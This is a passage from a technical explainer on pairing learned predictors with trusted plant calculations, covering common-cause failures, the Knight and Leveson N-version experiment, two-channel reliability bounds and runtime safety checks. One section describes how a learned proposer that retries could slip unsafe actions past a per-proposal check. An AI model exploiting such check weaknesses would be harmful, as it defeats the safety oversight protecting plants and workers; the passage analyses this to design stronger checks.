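This reply is right that the input has to come from somewhere, but the source need not be a learned model. An operator could take the demand from the same day last week and adjust it for the weather. A learned forecast has to be more accurate than that estimate. If it cut the largest error from 600 to 400 megawatts, for example, the operator could keep 200 megawatts less in reserve.

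The power-flow calculation also gives little protection against a bad forecast. Settings that meet every limit at a demand of 10,000 megawatts will still leave the grid 600 megawatts short if demand is 10,600. Adelard warns more generally that when nothing else can perform a function, the plant depends entirely on the AI for it and failures may be harder to detect. Demand forecasts are one of the easier cases, because the true figure is known the next day and reserves cover moderate errors in the meantime.

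The remaining reply is that the calculation may be biased, as with the thermal limits of boiling-water reactors. This is a good reason not to run a plant on an uncorrected calculation, but sceptics can answer that engineers should use the simplest correction available. A learned correction is worth considering only if it works better than subtracting a constant or improving the physics in the calculation.

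People who rely on this reply also give up part of the case for checking. If the steel is at 284 °C and the heat balance gives 291 °C, a comparator with a tight tolerance will reject a correct prediction. Widening the tolerance to 10 degrees would make the comparator accept it, but the comparator would then also accept a prediction of 281 °C on a day when the steel really was at 291 °C. Only separate measurements of the hottest point could show that the predictor is more accurate than the heat balance.

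## Whether the two layers fail independently

A comparison can expose an error only if the two figures are wrong at different times or by different amounts. In the earlier example, where both layers give 284 °C while the steel is at 296 °C, all four authority rules fail. Rule (a) has no gap to flag, rules (b) and (c) both return 284, and rule (d) has no difference to apply. Because the figures agree, nobody calls an operator. The sceptics' fixed cap on heater power still works because it does not depend on a comparison.

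### Five ways to fail together

The simplest shared cause of failure is a faulty sensor. With an inlet temperature of 110 °C, a power of 905 kW and a flow reading of 10, the vessel formula from the previous section, T = inlet temperature + 2P/F, gives 291 °C. If the flow meter has drifted and the true flow is 9.5, the steel is at 300.5 °C, which is over the limit. The calculation still gives 291 °C and the predictor, which uses the same flow reading, still gives 284 °C, so the gap stays at its usual 7 degrees. Staff at the boiling-water reactor with faulty detectors were luckier, because the bad readings raised the official figure but not the learned one.

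Engineers may also have trained the predictor on the calculation's own outputs. Let T be the true temperature, b the calculation's error and e the error the predictor makes in copying the calculation. Then

C = T + b

P = C + e = T + b + e

P − C = e

The calculation's error b cancels out of the comparison. If scale has made the calculation 10 degrees too low and the predictor copies it to within half a degree, the comparator shows a difference of at most half a degree. A learned stand-in for a reactor core simulator, trained on the simulator's own runs, has this weakness. Comparing it with the simulator is a good way to detect errors in the copy, but doesn't show whether the simulator matches the core.

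Two layers with no data in common can still share an assumption about the plant. If the heat balance assumes clean steel and the predictor learned from test runs in a new vessel, both estimates will be too low once scale builds up. Critical heat flux is a real example, because the standard lookup table and the learned models both rely heavily on single-tube experiments.

Shared software or timing can also make both layers wrong together. Suppose one plant computer passes readings to both layers and freezes for 10 minutes while the vessel heats at 1.0 °C a minute. Both figures end up 10 °C too low, and the gap between them does not change. Adelard expects language models to write more and more of the code in commercial software, so two products from different vendors could also contain the same mistake from the same model.

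Finally, some operating conditions are hard for both layers even when the layers share no parts or assumptions. For example, when a pipe is half blocked, the heat balance is wrong because liquid no longer flows evenly round the vessel, and the predictor is wrong because no test run included a blockage. This cause of joint failure is the hardest to design out, and most of the classic research on independence is about it.

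### Twenty-seven programs, one million tests

That research began with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. Its supporters assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

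Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each used the same specification to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the 241 results that each program produced per case with those of a trusted reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure.

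The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two tests eight failed at once. To see what independence would predict, one can take each program's own failure rate and calculate

P(more than one fails) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

This gives about 126 tests in a million, a tenth of the number observed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

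For example, a program from Virginia failed in 323 tests and one from California failed in 936. The California program failed in all 323 of the tests that the Virginia program failed, though they would probably have had no failures in common if they had failed independently.

Ordinary mistakes caused this. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not think an unclear specification had caused any of the common faults they studied.

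The experiment covered a single problem, and its programs were short and mostly written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. However, the programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the common mistakes. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. The subject is topical again because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

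A second program is still useful. Based on the published counts, a program picked at random failed in about 700 tests per million, and a random pair failed together in about 13. That is over 30 times the rate of about 0.4 expected if failures were independent, but only about a fiftieth of the rate for a single program. A comparator might do a little better than these figures suggest, because two programs that fail on the same test may give different wrong answers, which would raise an alarm.

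### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how separate teams can produce failures that coincide. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. A hard input has a high θ. If inputs arrive at random, the average failure probability of one program is

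p = E[θ(x)]

Two programmers working separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so the average probability that both fail is

E[θ(x)²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programs developed independently fail independently only in that case. Otherwise, when one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes it more likely that the other has failed too.

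The size of the effect depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In the table, each layer always fails in 1% of cases overall.

| Where a layer may fail | One layer fails | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance in every plant state | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% chance in a tenth of states, none elsewhere | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% chance in a fiftieth of states, none elsewhere | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
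| Certain in a hundredth of states, none elsewhere | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Adding a third estimate does not solve this problem. In a state where each method fails with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.65, which is slightly worse than a single method.

Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from one population of programmers, whereas a predictor and a plant calculation use different methods. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, quote a later result for that case. If the two methods have failure probabilities pA and pB and their own difficulty functions θA and θB, then

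P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance can be negative, which is the best argument for pairing a learned model with physics instead of another learned model. If the heat balance failed only in ordinary running, because of scale, and the predictor failed only in rare states, because of missing data, they would never fail together. But both fail in the case of the half-blocked pipe, which is a rare state. Engineers would need evidence about which kind of state dominates before they claimed that using different methods makes joint failure less likely.

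### When one layer may be free of faults

Covariances are very hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for one kind of design. Littlewood had come across it in the early 1990s while helping to assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. That system has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs on about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

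Engineers usually rate such equipment by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. Littlewood and Rushby use this measure for the complex channel, A. For the simple channel, B, they use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that at least one situation exists in which it would fail. The argument then has four steps:

1. If A works or B is perfect, the system works. So it can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
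2. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, which does not vary from one demand to the next. So once the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand gives no information about it.
4. The probabilities therefore multiply, and the system's failure probability is at most pA × pB.

If A fails on 1 demand in 100 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, multiplying the two figures gives a system that fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. As the table of difficulties shows, this multiplication is not justified for two ordinary channels that each fail on 1 demand in 100.

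Shared faults need a separate term. If C is the probability of a fault that defeats both channels, the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

Suppose both channels depend on a sensor that is faulty on 1 demand in 1,000. The bound is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011, or 1 in 909, and the sensor accounts for over 90% of it. The next table shows the gain from further work on each part.

| Case | Bound on system failure |
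|---|---|
| No shared fault | 1 in 10,000 |
| Shared sensor fault, 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 909 |
| The same, with channel A ten times more reliable | 1 in 990 |
| The same, with the sensor fault ten times rarer instead | 1 in 5,000 |

Spending money on a better predictor gains a plant almost nothing if both layers read the same flow meter. Littlewood and Rushby reach a similar conclusion for systems that must be much more reliable. They think 1 in 10,000 is achievable for each channel, which would give 1 in 100 million, but they doubt that assessors could easily justify a shared-fault probability below 1 in 100,000.

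The two starting figures are also uncertain, and doubts about them may be related. If testers see A fail, they may doubt that the designers understood the requirements, which would also count against B. Littlewood and Povyakalo offer one answer, which is to multiply the claimed failure probabilities and add the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% sure that each layer fails on at most 1 demand in 100 can then be 90% sure that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000.

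### Assumptions that a plant pair may break

The first assumption is that either channel can produce the safe outcome by itself. For the vessel, this is true only under rule (c), which uses the higher temperature. Under rule (b), a correct warning from the predictor has no effect, so the combined failure probability is that of the calculation alone. Under rule (d), a bad predictor can lower a correctly calculated temperature by up to 4 degrees.

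A predictor that proposes actions, with a calculation that can veto them, is closer to what Littlewood and Rushby call a monitored architecture. For this they give

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × p

where F is how often the first component fails, p is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the failure rate from parts that the two share. If the predictor makes ten dangerous proposals a year, p is 1 in 100 and shared faults let one through every five years, the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 a year. The shared parts again contribute more than the rest.

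A more serious difficulty is that the calculation cannot be perfect. Even if its code has no errors, the heat balance is still a model of the vessel, and it is more accurate with clean steel than with scale. Littlewood and Rushby argue that perfection is the wrong idea for any internal model of the outside world, because such a model works better in some cases than in others. Step 3 therefore no longer applies, and the covariance must be included again. If most failures of both layers occur in the same tenth of plant states, the right figure may be 1 in 1,000 or worse, even with perfect sensors.

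They illustrate this with American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible and therefore as a sign that a data link had failed. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

The protection system fits the role of the simple channel better than the calculation does. A hard-wired circuit that compares a measured temperature with a fixed setting might well have no design faults, although a person would still have to choose the right setting and trust the thermometer.

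Littlewood and Rushby also assume that little or no equipment links the channels, but a comparator links them. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier, but the one it chose had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device that monitored the fuel level correctly raised an alarm, but the logic for choosing between the layers made the warning computer ignore that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

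The independence assumption is also hard to justify by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify it at the very high reliability levels of life-critical systems. They also find the arguments from judgement too weak for engineers to simply assume it.

### Evidence from digital plant controls

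The largest recent review is the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, prepared by Idaho National Laboratory and published in June 2026. It covers conventional digital equipment, so it is evidence about shared faults in plants generally, not about learned predictors.

One of the studies it summarises found 97 digital failure events in reports from American nuclear plants between 2005 and 2016, of which 18 were potential or confirmed common-cause failures. At Palo Verde 2 in 2005, for example, a hardware failure in the core protection calculators could have affected several redundant channels. These computers calculate how close the fuel is to its limits and can shut the reactor down, so they perform engineering calculations in the sense used here.

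In an older Electric Power Research Institute study covering 1987 to 2006, 27 of 49 events in safety-related systems involved a defect present in more than one redundant channel, but none actually caused the whole system to fail. The only potential system-wide failure that the study linked to software came from an automatic self-test, which could have blocked the signal for emergency cooling water under certain conditions. Designers had added the self-test to make the system more dependable, and adding a comparator could introduce a similar risk.

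Of 273 events in other systems, 77 involved common defects. That is a smaller share, but according to the NRC's review, these systems are more vulnerable because they often share power supplies and communication links. Most learned predictors would probably be used first in these systems. None of these counts gives a failure probability, because plants report failures but seldom record how often equipment worked.

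In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) found 43 digital events in the reports for 2016 to 2023, 20 of which involved software. In a broader industry database they identified 636 possible digital failures since 1997. The plant process computer was the affected system in 167 of them and the core monitoring system in 31. A plant might well run both a margin calculation and a learned predictor on one of these systems, in which case a single failure could stop or freeze both. The records give no cause for 61% of the software-related failures and 88% of the hardware-related ones, so they cannot be used to calculate how often one fault would reach both layers.

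No published study appears to measure how often a learned predictor and an independent plant calculation are wrong together. Grosvenor and colleagues argue on design grounds that a checker should differ from the proposer in both function and implementation, but they do not measure the benefit.

The critical heat flux results described earlier hint that the two layers can fail together. When researchers moved from single tubes to bundles, the median errors of the plain lookup table and of its best corrected version both roughly doubled, as Eckhardt and Lee's account would suggest. Some link was inevitable, though, because the correction is built on the table. In the smaller study by Furlong and colleagues, the plain and corrected tables erred in opposite directions in six of the eight bundle tests, so a comparator would have registered a gap.

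The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) also warn that an AI system used at several reactors could introduce a common-cause failure at all of them. A utility that installs one predictor across its fleet saves money and pools its data, but a flaw in that predictor could produce wrong predictions at every plant at around the same time.

### Remedies and their limits

Separate sensors deal with the largest term in the bound. Suppose the predictor gets its own flow meter, while the calculation's meter drifts as before and the calculation still gives 291. The predictor now uses the true flow of 9.5. If it still runs 7 degrees below the real temperature, it gives 293.5, so it moves from 7 degrees below the calculation to 2.5 above it. The benefit depends on what the alarm measures. An alarm on the size of the gap, with a threshold of 5 degrees, would stop sounding just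 as the steel passed the limit. An alarm on the change from the usual gap would register 9.5 degrees and sound.

Two meters of the same make may still fail together, for example if a technician calibrates both with the same faulty instrument or the same deposits foul both. If 5% of sensor faults affect both meters, the shared term in the earlier example falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the bound becomes about 1 in 6,700. This is much better than 1 in 909 but well short of what two independent meters would give. Measuring different quantities is safer. Littlewood and Rushby note that nuclear protection systems commonly use separate channels for temperature, pressure and flow. However, a predictor without the best sensors may be less accurate. Even healthy sensors have uncertainties, which limit what any check can guarantee.

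Having separate teams build the two layers helps less than one might hope. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked at two universities more than 2,000 miles apart and made the same mistakes. They also shared a specification, as two plant teams would if both received the same description of the vessel. Requiring different methods is probably better than relying on different people to think differently. For instance, one layer could use a heat balance and the other a predictor based on vibration or wall-temperature readings. Standards for safety systems have their own rules on independence, but two layers that meet them can still fail together when the plant is in a state that is hard to assess.

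Training the predictor on measurements instead of calculated values stops it from inheriting the calculation's errors. In the notation used above, P becomes T + e and the gap becomes e − b, so the calculation's error is visible again. But the vessel has measurements only from test runs with a temporary probe, which covered ordinary conditions. For the thermal limits of a boiling-water reactor, the closest thing to a measurement is the online value, which is itself an adjusted calculation.

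Adelard advises against relying heavily on an alarm for unfamiliar inputs to cover the remaining gaps, because engineers have to build the alarm from the predictor's training data and it therefore shares many of the predictor's problems.

The two layers can also become less independent after installation. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Something similar could happen if engineers retrain the predictor every time it disagrees with the calculation. Disagreements would become rarer, which staff might take as progress, but the retraining would also remove those in which the predictor had been right. A safer policy is to retrain only after a measurement has shown which figure was wrong.

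## What a check can guarantee when the plant is only partly measured

Those who think the calculation should decide argue that safety then depends only on the check, so staff can retrain or replace the predictor without repeating the safety review. Hobbs and colleagues note that this leaves open who verifies the check itself.

A reactor simulation largely supports the promise. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, simulated a pressurised-water reactor that follows changes in electricity demand. The balance of power between the two halves of the core had to stay within 5 percentage points of a target. An optimising controller manages this but can take up to a minute to make a single decision. They trained 20 neural networks of each of four designs to imitate the controller, and applied the same check to all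 of them. The check simulates the next 30 minutes under the network's proposal and hands control to the optimiser if the balance would go outside the limit.

| Demand pattern | Runs within the limit, networks alone | Runs within the limit, with the check | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 94–97% | 99.8–99.9% | 1.6% |
| Sudden reversals, absent from training | 10–26% | 98.5–98.7% | 3.1% |

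With the check in place, the network's design made almost no difference to safety, but it still affected performance. On the unfamiliar patterns, the accumulated squared deviation from the target was 14% higher than the optimiser's with the best design and 26% higher with the worst.

Even with the check, the networks were less safe than the optimiser, which stayed within the limit in every one of these runs because Beja-Battais and colleagues had selected runs in which it did. One reason is that the check looks only 30 minutes ahead and does not check whether a safe action will still exist after that. In these runs the check had an accurate model of the reactor and complete knowledge of its state, but a check in a working plant would have neither.

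### Repeated proposals

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, draft, September 2026) works out mathematically when the guarantee holds. It begins with a common kind of check that fails.

Suppose a check tests each proposal separately and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. That sounds like a 5% risk. But many learned systems try something else after a refusal, or generate dozens of candidates and use one that passes. If all the candidates are bad and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in k tries is

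1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. Repeated tries are enough to cause this, even if the predictor is not adversarial.

The risk from retries depends heavily on whether the check's errors are independent. If they all have one cause, such as a wrong temperature, the risk stays at 5% however many retries there are. In the worst case the errors never overlap, so the risk is 50% after 10 tries and a bad proposal is certain to get through after 20. With the vessel's check, retries would probably add little risk, because most of its errors would come from the same wrong starting temperature. Retries are more dangerous with a check that runs a new random simulation for each candidate.

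The remedy is to work out the whole set of allowed actions before looking at any proposal. Starting from 291 °C, the vessel's check would allow any heating rate from 0 to 1.2 °C a minute. If that set contains no bad action, a predictor can submit a million proposals without getting a bad one through. If it does contain one, some predictor will sooner or later propose it. In symbols, let x be the plant's true state, V(x) the actions that keep the plant within its limits and leave the fallback able to recover it, and A the set that the check allows. Then

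highest chance, over all predictors, of carrying out a bad proposal = P(A is not contained in V(x))

The right-hand side does not depend on the predictor, so the figure holds for any predictor, even an adversarial one that has access to the true state. A "bad" action here is one that has not been proven safe, and many such actions would do no damage.

### Adding up the risk over time

Two more conditions are necessary. The first is that the predictor must be able to affect the equipment only through the check. Engineers could break this condition without noticing if they skipped the check whenever the predictor's confidence was high to save computing time, because a bad predictor's confidence can be high every time. Letting the predictor remove actions from the allowed set is harmless, so the one-way rule described earlier is compatible with the guarantee.

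The plant also needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe at design time. With both conditions met, Wan and colleagues show that

P(the plant breaks a limit during the period) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the chance that the plant's true state is ever outside the range of states the check covers. εₜ is the chance that, at step t, the check allows an action that is unsafe for at least one state in that range. η is the chance that the design-time proof does not hold.

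The sum over steps can grow quickly. A check that runs every 5 minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so an error rate of one in a million per decision adds about 0.105 to the yearly bound. This is a good reason to use a deterministic calculation. If engineers have proved that its method always gives a safe set for the range it receives, every εₜ is zero. The bound is then 0.0021 if Γ is 1 in 500 a year and η is 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the estimate of the plant's state.

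Γ is easy to set too low. A range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at each reading will almost certainly miss it at some point in a year. Using several ranges together also makes a miss more likely. If 13 quantities each have an independent 95% range, all 13 true values are inside their ranges only 51% of the time.

### Two plant states that look alike

A check can always keep Γ low by accounting for a very wide range of possible states, but it may then refuse nearly every proposal. Suppose a vessel's sensors give the same readings whether the wall is clean and the steel is at 289 °C or the wall has scale on it and the steel is at 293 °C. The predictor proposes heating at 1.0 °C a minute for 5 minutes. With the usual overshoot of 3 °C, the clean vessel would peak at 297 °C and the scaled one at 301 °C. Because the check has only the readings, it must make the same decision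 in both cases. Allowing the proposal would overheat the scaled vessel, while refusing it would needlessly reduce the clean vessel's output.

Wan and colleagues express this as

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the largest chance, in the dangerous state, that the check's allowed set contains a bad action. β is the largest chance, in the harmless state, that the check refuses the good action. δ measures how well the sensor readings distinguish the two states. It is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both states and 1 if they never overlap.

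In the harmless state, the check allows the action with a probability of at least 1 − β. The probability of any response differs by at most δ between the two states, so in the dangerous state the check still allows the action with a probability of at least 1 − β − δ. Allowing it there is an error, so α must be at least 1 − β − δ.

Suppose engineers fit the vessel with a sensor that does respond to the 4-degree difference, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The table shows how often a check can accept the good proposal while accepting the bad one at most 1% of the time.

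| Evidence from the new sensor | δ | Upper limit from the inequality | Best possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| One reading | 0.68 | 69% | 37% |
| Average of four independent readings | 0.95 | 96% | 95% |

More readings help a great deal, but only if the sensor responds to the difference at all. The old sensors in the first row do not, so taking more readings from them would not help.

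A similar problem contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, described in the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it was closed. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so staff relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. They assumed that a high level there meant the core was under water. The reactor was losing water through the valve, but staff cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

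An automatic check that used only the pressuriser level and the valve indication would probably have made the same mistake. But the pressure in the cooling system had fallen, which was some evidence of the leak. Before engineers accept that two plant states look alike, they should find out whether the check leaves out a reading that would distinguish them.

If nothing can tell the states apart, Wan and colleagues give three options. Engineers may be able to rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by proving that monthly cleaning keeps the scale too thin to matter. The check can also allow only actions that are safe in both states. For the vessel, heating at 0.8 °C a minute would be safe in both, because even from 293 °C the steel would peak at exactly 300 °C. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over.

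A plant could also accept a small, stated risk. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) estimates the plant's state with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings with a model, and gives an explicit probability that the plant stays safe.

### Allowing for errors in the measurement and the model

As in the earlier example, an uncertainty of ±2 °C in the 291 °C measurement raises the possible peak at 1.0 °C a minute from 299 to 301 °C, so the comparator has to reject that rate. The range of allowed rates shrinks from 0–1.2 to 0–0.8 °C a minute.

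Robust safety filters build this allowance into the control rule. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, require an action to be safe for every state that could have produced the reading. Testing all those states is difficult, so they tighten the filter's condition in proportion to the largest possible error. With the barrier function used earlier for the vessel, an estimate T and a largest error E, the heating rate r has to satisfy

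r ≤ 0.2 × (297 − T) − 0.2 × E

For T = 291 and E = 2, this gives 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, as before. The full version also penalises large actions if their effect depends on the uncertain state.

Dean and colleagues assume that a perfect interpretation of the measurement would identify the state uniquely. That assumption does not hold for the vessel that may have scale on its wall. Engineers can still protect the vessel by making E large enough to cover both a clean and a scaled wall, but only if somebody has thought of the possibility of scale.

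*Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows that the allowance only has to cover errors in the dangerous direction. If the calculation could be 2 degrees too low or 10 degrees too high, E is still 2. The filter can also be combined with a fallback. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the true state is safe as long as the estimated state stays inside a suitably smaller region. For the vessel, if the estimate is at most 295, the steel is at most 297, the highest temperature from which cutting the heater still works.

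Making the allowance as large as possible would be a mistake. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that extreme robustness settings can make a controller's output swing sharply when the estimate changes slightly. Sometimes no action meets the tightened condition. Dean and colleagues mention that designers often let the software relax the condition then, at a heavy penalty. This keeps the controller running but gives up the guarantee when it may matter most, so switching to the fallback seems safer.

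The calculation can also be wrong about how the plant will respond. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) gives an example from a simulated salt-cooled reactor where one coolant temperature had a limit of 890 kelvin. The check predicted that a requested power change would break the limit, so it adjusted the request. But its fast model, which was itself learned, slightly underestimated the temperature while the power was changing, and the adjusted request still broke the limit in a more detailed simulation. A plant that uses such a model as its check has to validate it as strictly as any other safety calculation, because only the protection system is left to catch its errors.

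Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more detailed model may be less accurate than the simpler one it replaces. The alternative is to give the simpler model a range of possible responses. The exact set of states the plant could then reach is usually hard to compute, so engineers check the corners of a slightly larger box that contains it. The extra states in the box lead to more refusals.

### What the allowances cost

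Allowances permanently reduce output because they lower the temperature at which the vessel can run. The table uses the earlier vessel formula, with an inlet temperature of 110 °C and a flow of 10.

| Errors the check allows for | Highest heating rate at an estimate of 291 (°C a minute) | Highest estimate the vessel can hold (°C) | Heater power there (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 297 | 935 |
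| Measurement error of 2 degrees | 0.8 | 295 | 925 |
| The same, and an overshoot of 5 degrees instead of 3 | 0.4 | 293 | 915 |

Each 2-degree allowance reduces the heater's power by about 1%. Nuclear plants lose output in a similar way, even without a learned predictor. *Final Safety Evaluation Associated for EPRI Technical Report 3002018337* (James, 2023) gives the example of a reactor licensed for 3,500 megawatts of heat. Its safety analysis assumes 3,570 megawatts, because the measured power may be wrong by 2%. If the operator cuts the uncertainty to 0.6%, or 21 megawatts, the licensed power can rise to 3,549 megawatts with the same safety analysis.

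Better measurement is therefore worth money. The NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* puts the power increases it allows at less than 2%. At Catawba 1, measuring feedwater flow more precisely raised the reactor's capacity by 1.7%, from 1,167 to 1,187 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Approves Measurement-Related Uprate at Duke Energy’s Catawba Reactor*.

The stated uncertainty can also be wrong. In January 2004 the NRC allowed Fort Calhoun to raise its power limit from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the vendor then warned that the flow meter might be inaccurate, and the operator returned to the old limit without having used the new one.

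James considers the same kind of error in a method that reduces the uncertainty by calculation, using physical relationships between the readings of existing instruments. NRC staff could not estimate the probability that the method would underestimate the flow or its uncertainty. They judged that in a reasonable worst case the reactor would run about 4.5% above the power assumed in its safety analysis, and that this would not immediately damage the fuel. If specialists cannot estimate that probability for a well-understood heat balance, an operator should be cautious about any precise value of Γ for a check on a learned predictor.

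### When staff can replace the model

Under the conditions that Wan and colleagues set, staff can retrain or replace the predictor without a new safety argument if it only proposes actions and they leave the state estimate, the check and the fallback unchanged. This does not apply to a predictor that supplies the temperature to the check or corrects the calculation, because retraining it changes the state estimate.

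Capping the predictor's correction is of limited help. If the calculation is accurate to 2 degrees and the predictor can shift it by up to 4 degrees, the corrected value could be 6 degrees too low. A check that allows for a 6-degree error is safe with any predictor, but it would not permit any further heating when the estimate is 291 °C.

Replacing the predictor can also undermine the guarantee indirectly. Suppose engineers arrived at the 2-degree uncertainty by comparing the calculation with a temporary probe during a year in which the old predictor kept the vessel below 285 °C. A new predictor might run it at 294 °C, where the calculation could be less accurate. The check and its settings would be the same, but the evidence for the 2-degree figure would no longer apply. Wan and colleagues require the uncertainty range to hold whatever the predictor does, and warn that a range calibrated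 under one controller may not. After a replacement, staff should at least find out whether the plant now operates in conditions the calibration did not cover.

The theorem also covers only one check on one path to the equipment. If separate checks using different information controlled the heater and the pump, engineers would have to work out the risk again.

Wan and colleagues did not test any of this on a plant or in a simulation. They assume that the sets of safe actions and the design-time proof already exist, although producing them might be most of the work at a chemical plant. The robust filters have had some testing, but on a Segway rather than a plant. Dean and colleagues used a simulated Segway, and Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, used a real one that estimated its position with a camera. A Segway trial is short and easy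 to repeat, whereas scale may take months to build up in a vessel.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends distinguishing between guarantees proved for a simplified model, guarantees that hold for disturbances up to a stated size, and guarantees that rest on hardware tests. An operator who reads that a check is "provably safe" should ask which kind the vendor means. None of these works gives measurements of Γ, εₜ or η for a working plant, so an operator has to find those values independently to use the bound.

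## How the combined system is tested before and during use

A plant has to test an estimate, a check or a fallback to find out how often it fails. Engineers need separate evidence about the calculation, the predictor, the comparator, and the whole system with its fallback.

Even if staff have used the calculation for decades to plan the next day's production, it needs new tests before it can veto an action every five minutes. Engineers have to compare its results with measurements across the whole range in which the predictor might run the plant, and confirm that it always finishes in time. They also have to test the predictor's accuracy on data that was not used to train it. The comparator is a short piece of conventional software, so they can prove that it applies the authority rule correctly. They have to show that the whole system, including relays, valves and people, keeps the plant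 safe after a dangerous output.

Good test results for one part of the system are weak evidence that the other parts work. Zheng and colleagues argue that a model's benchmark scores do not show that the whole system stays within its limits, because each step from sensor to action can lose or distort information.

### Three claims about a learned component

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Adelard describes three claims about a learned component that a safety case can include.

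The plant may be able to tolerate the component's failures, as with the bounded outputs described earlier. To rely on this, the owner has to show that no possible output leads to a hazard, even indirectly. Even a predictor that only writes to a diagnostic log can lead to a hazard if an operator acts on a wrong entry.

Another possible claim is that the component could cause a hazard but other parts of the system prevent it. This claim suits a plant with a comparator. The owner has to show that something detects the bad output and acts early enough, and that the plant has a safe state to go to. Adelard expects that a conventional system will rarely be able to take over an AI's task, so control will usually pass to a person. Plants that already have a trusted calculation are more likely to have a conventional system that can take over.

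The remaining claim is that the component prevents greater risks than it creates. Adelard's wording requires the benefit to be a reduction in other risks, so cheaper fuel would not be enough. The owner also has to count the new risks fairly. Suppose a robot saves workers ten trips a year into a radioactive area but gets stuck twice, and each rescue exposes staff to as much radiation as four ordinary trips. The net saving is then the radiation exposure from two trips a year.

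An owner can use different claims for different hazards. For the vessel under rule (c), a prediction that is too high only reduces production, so the plant can tolerate it. If the prediction is too low, the comparator uses the calculation's figure instead. Neither claim covers a faulty flow meter that gives both layers wrong readings, so the owner has to fix that problem or show that the predictor reduces some larger risk.

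### Tests on past data

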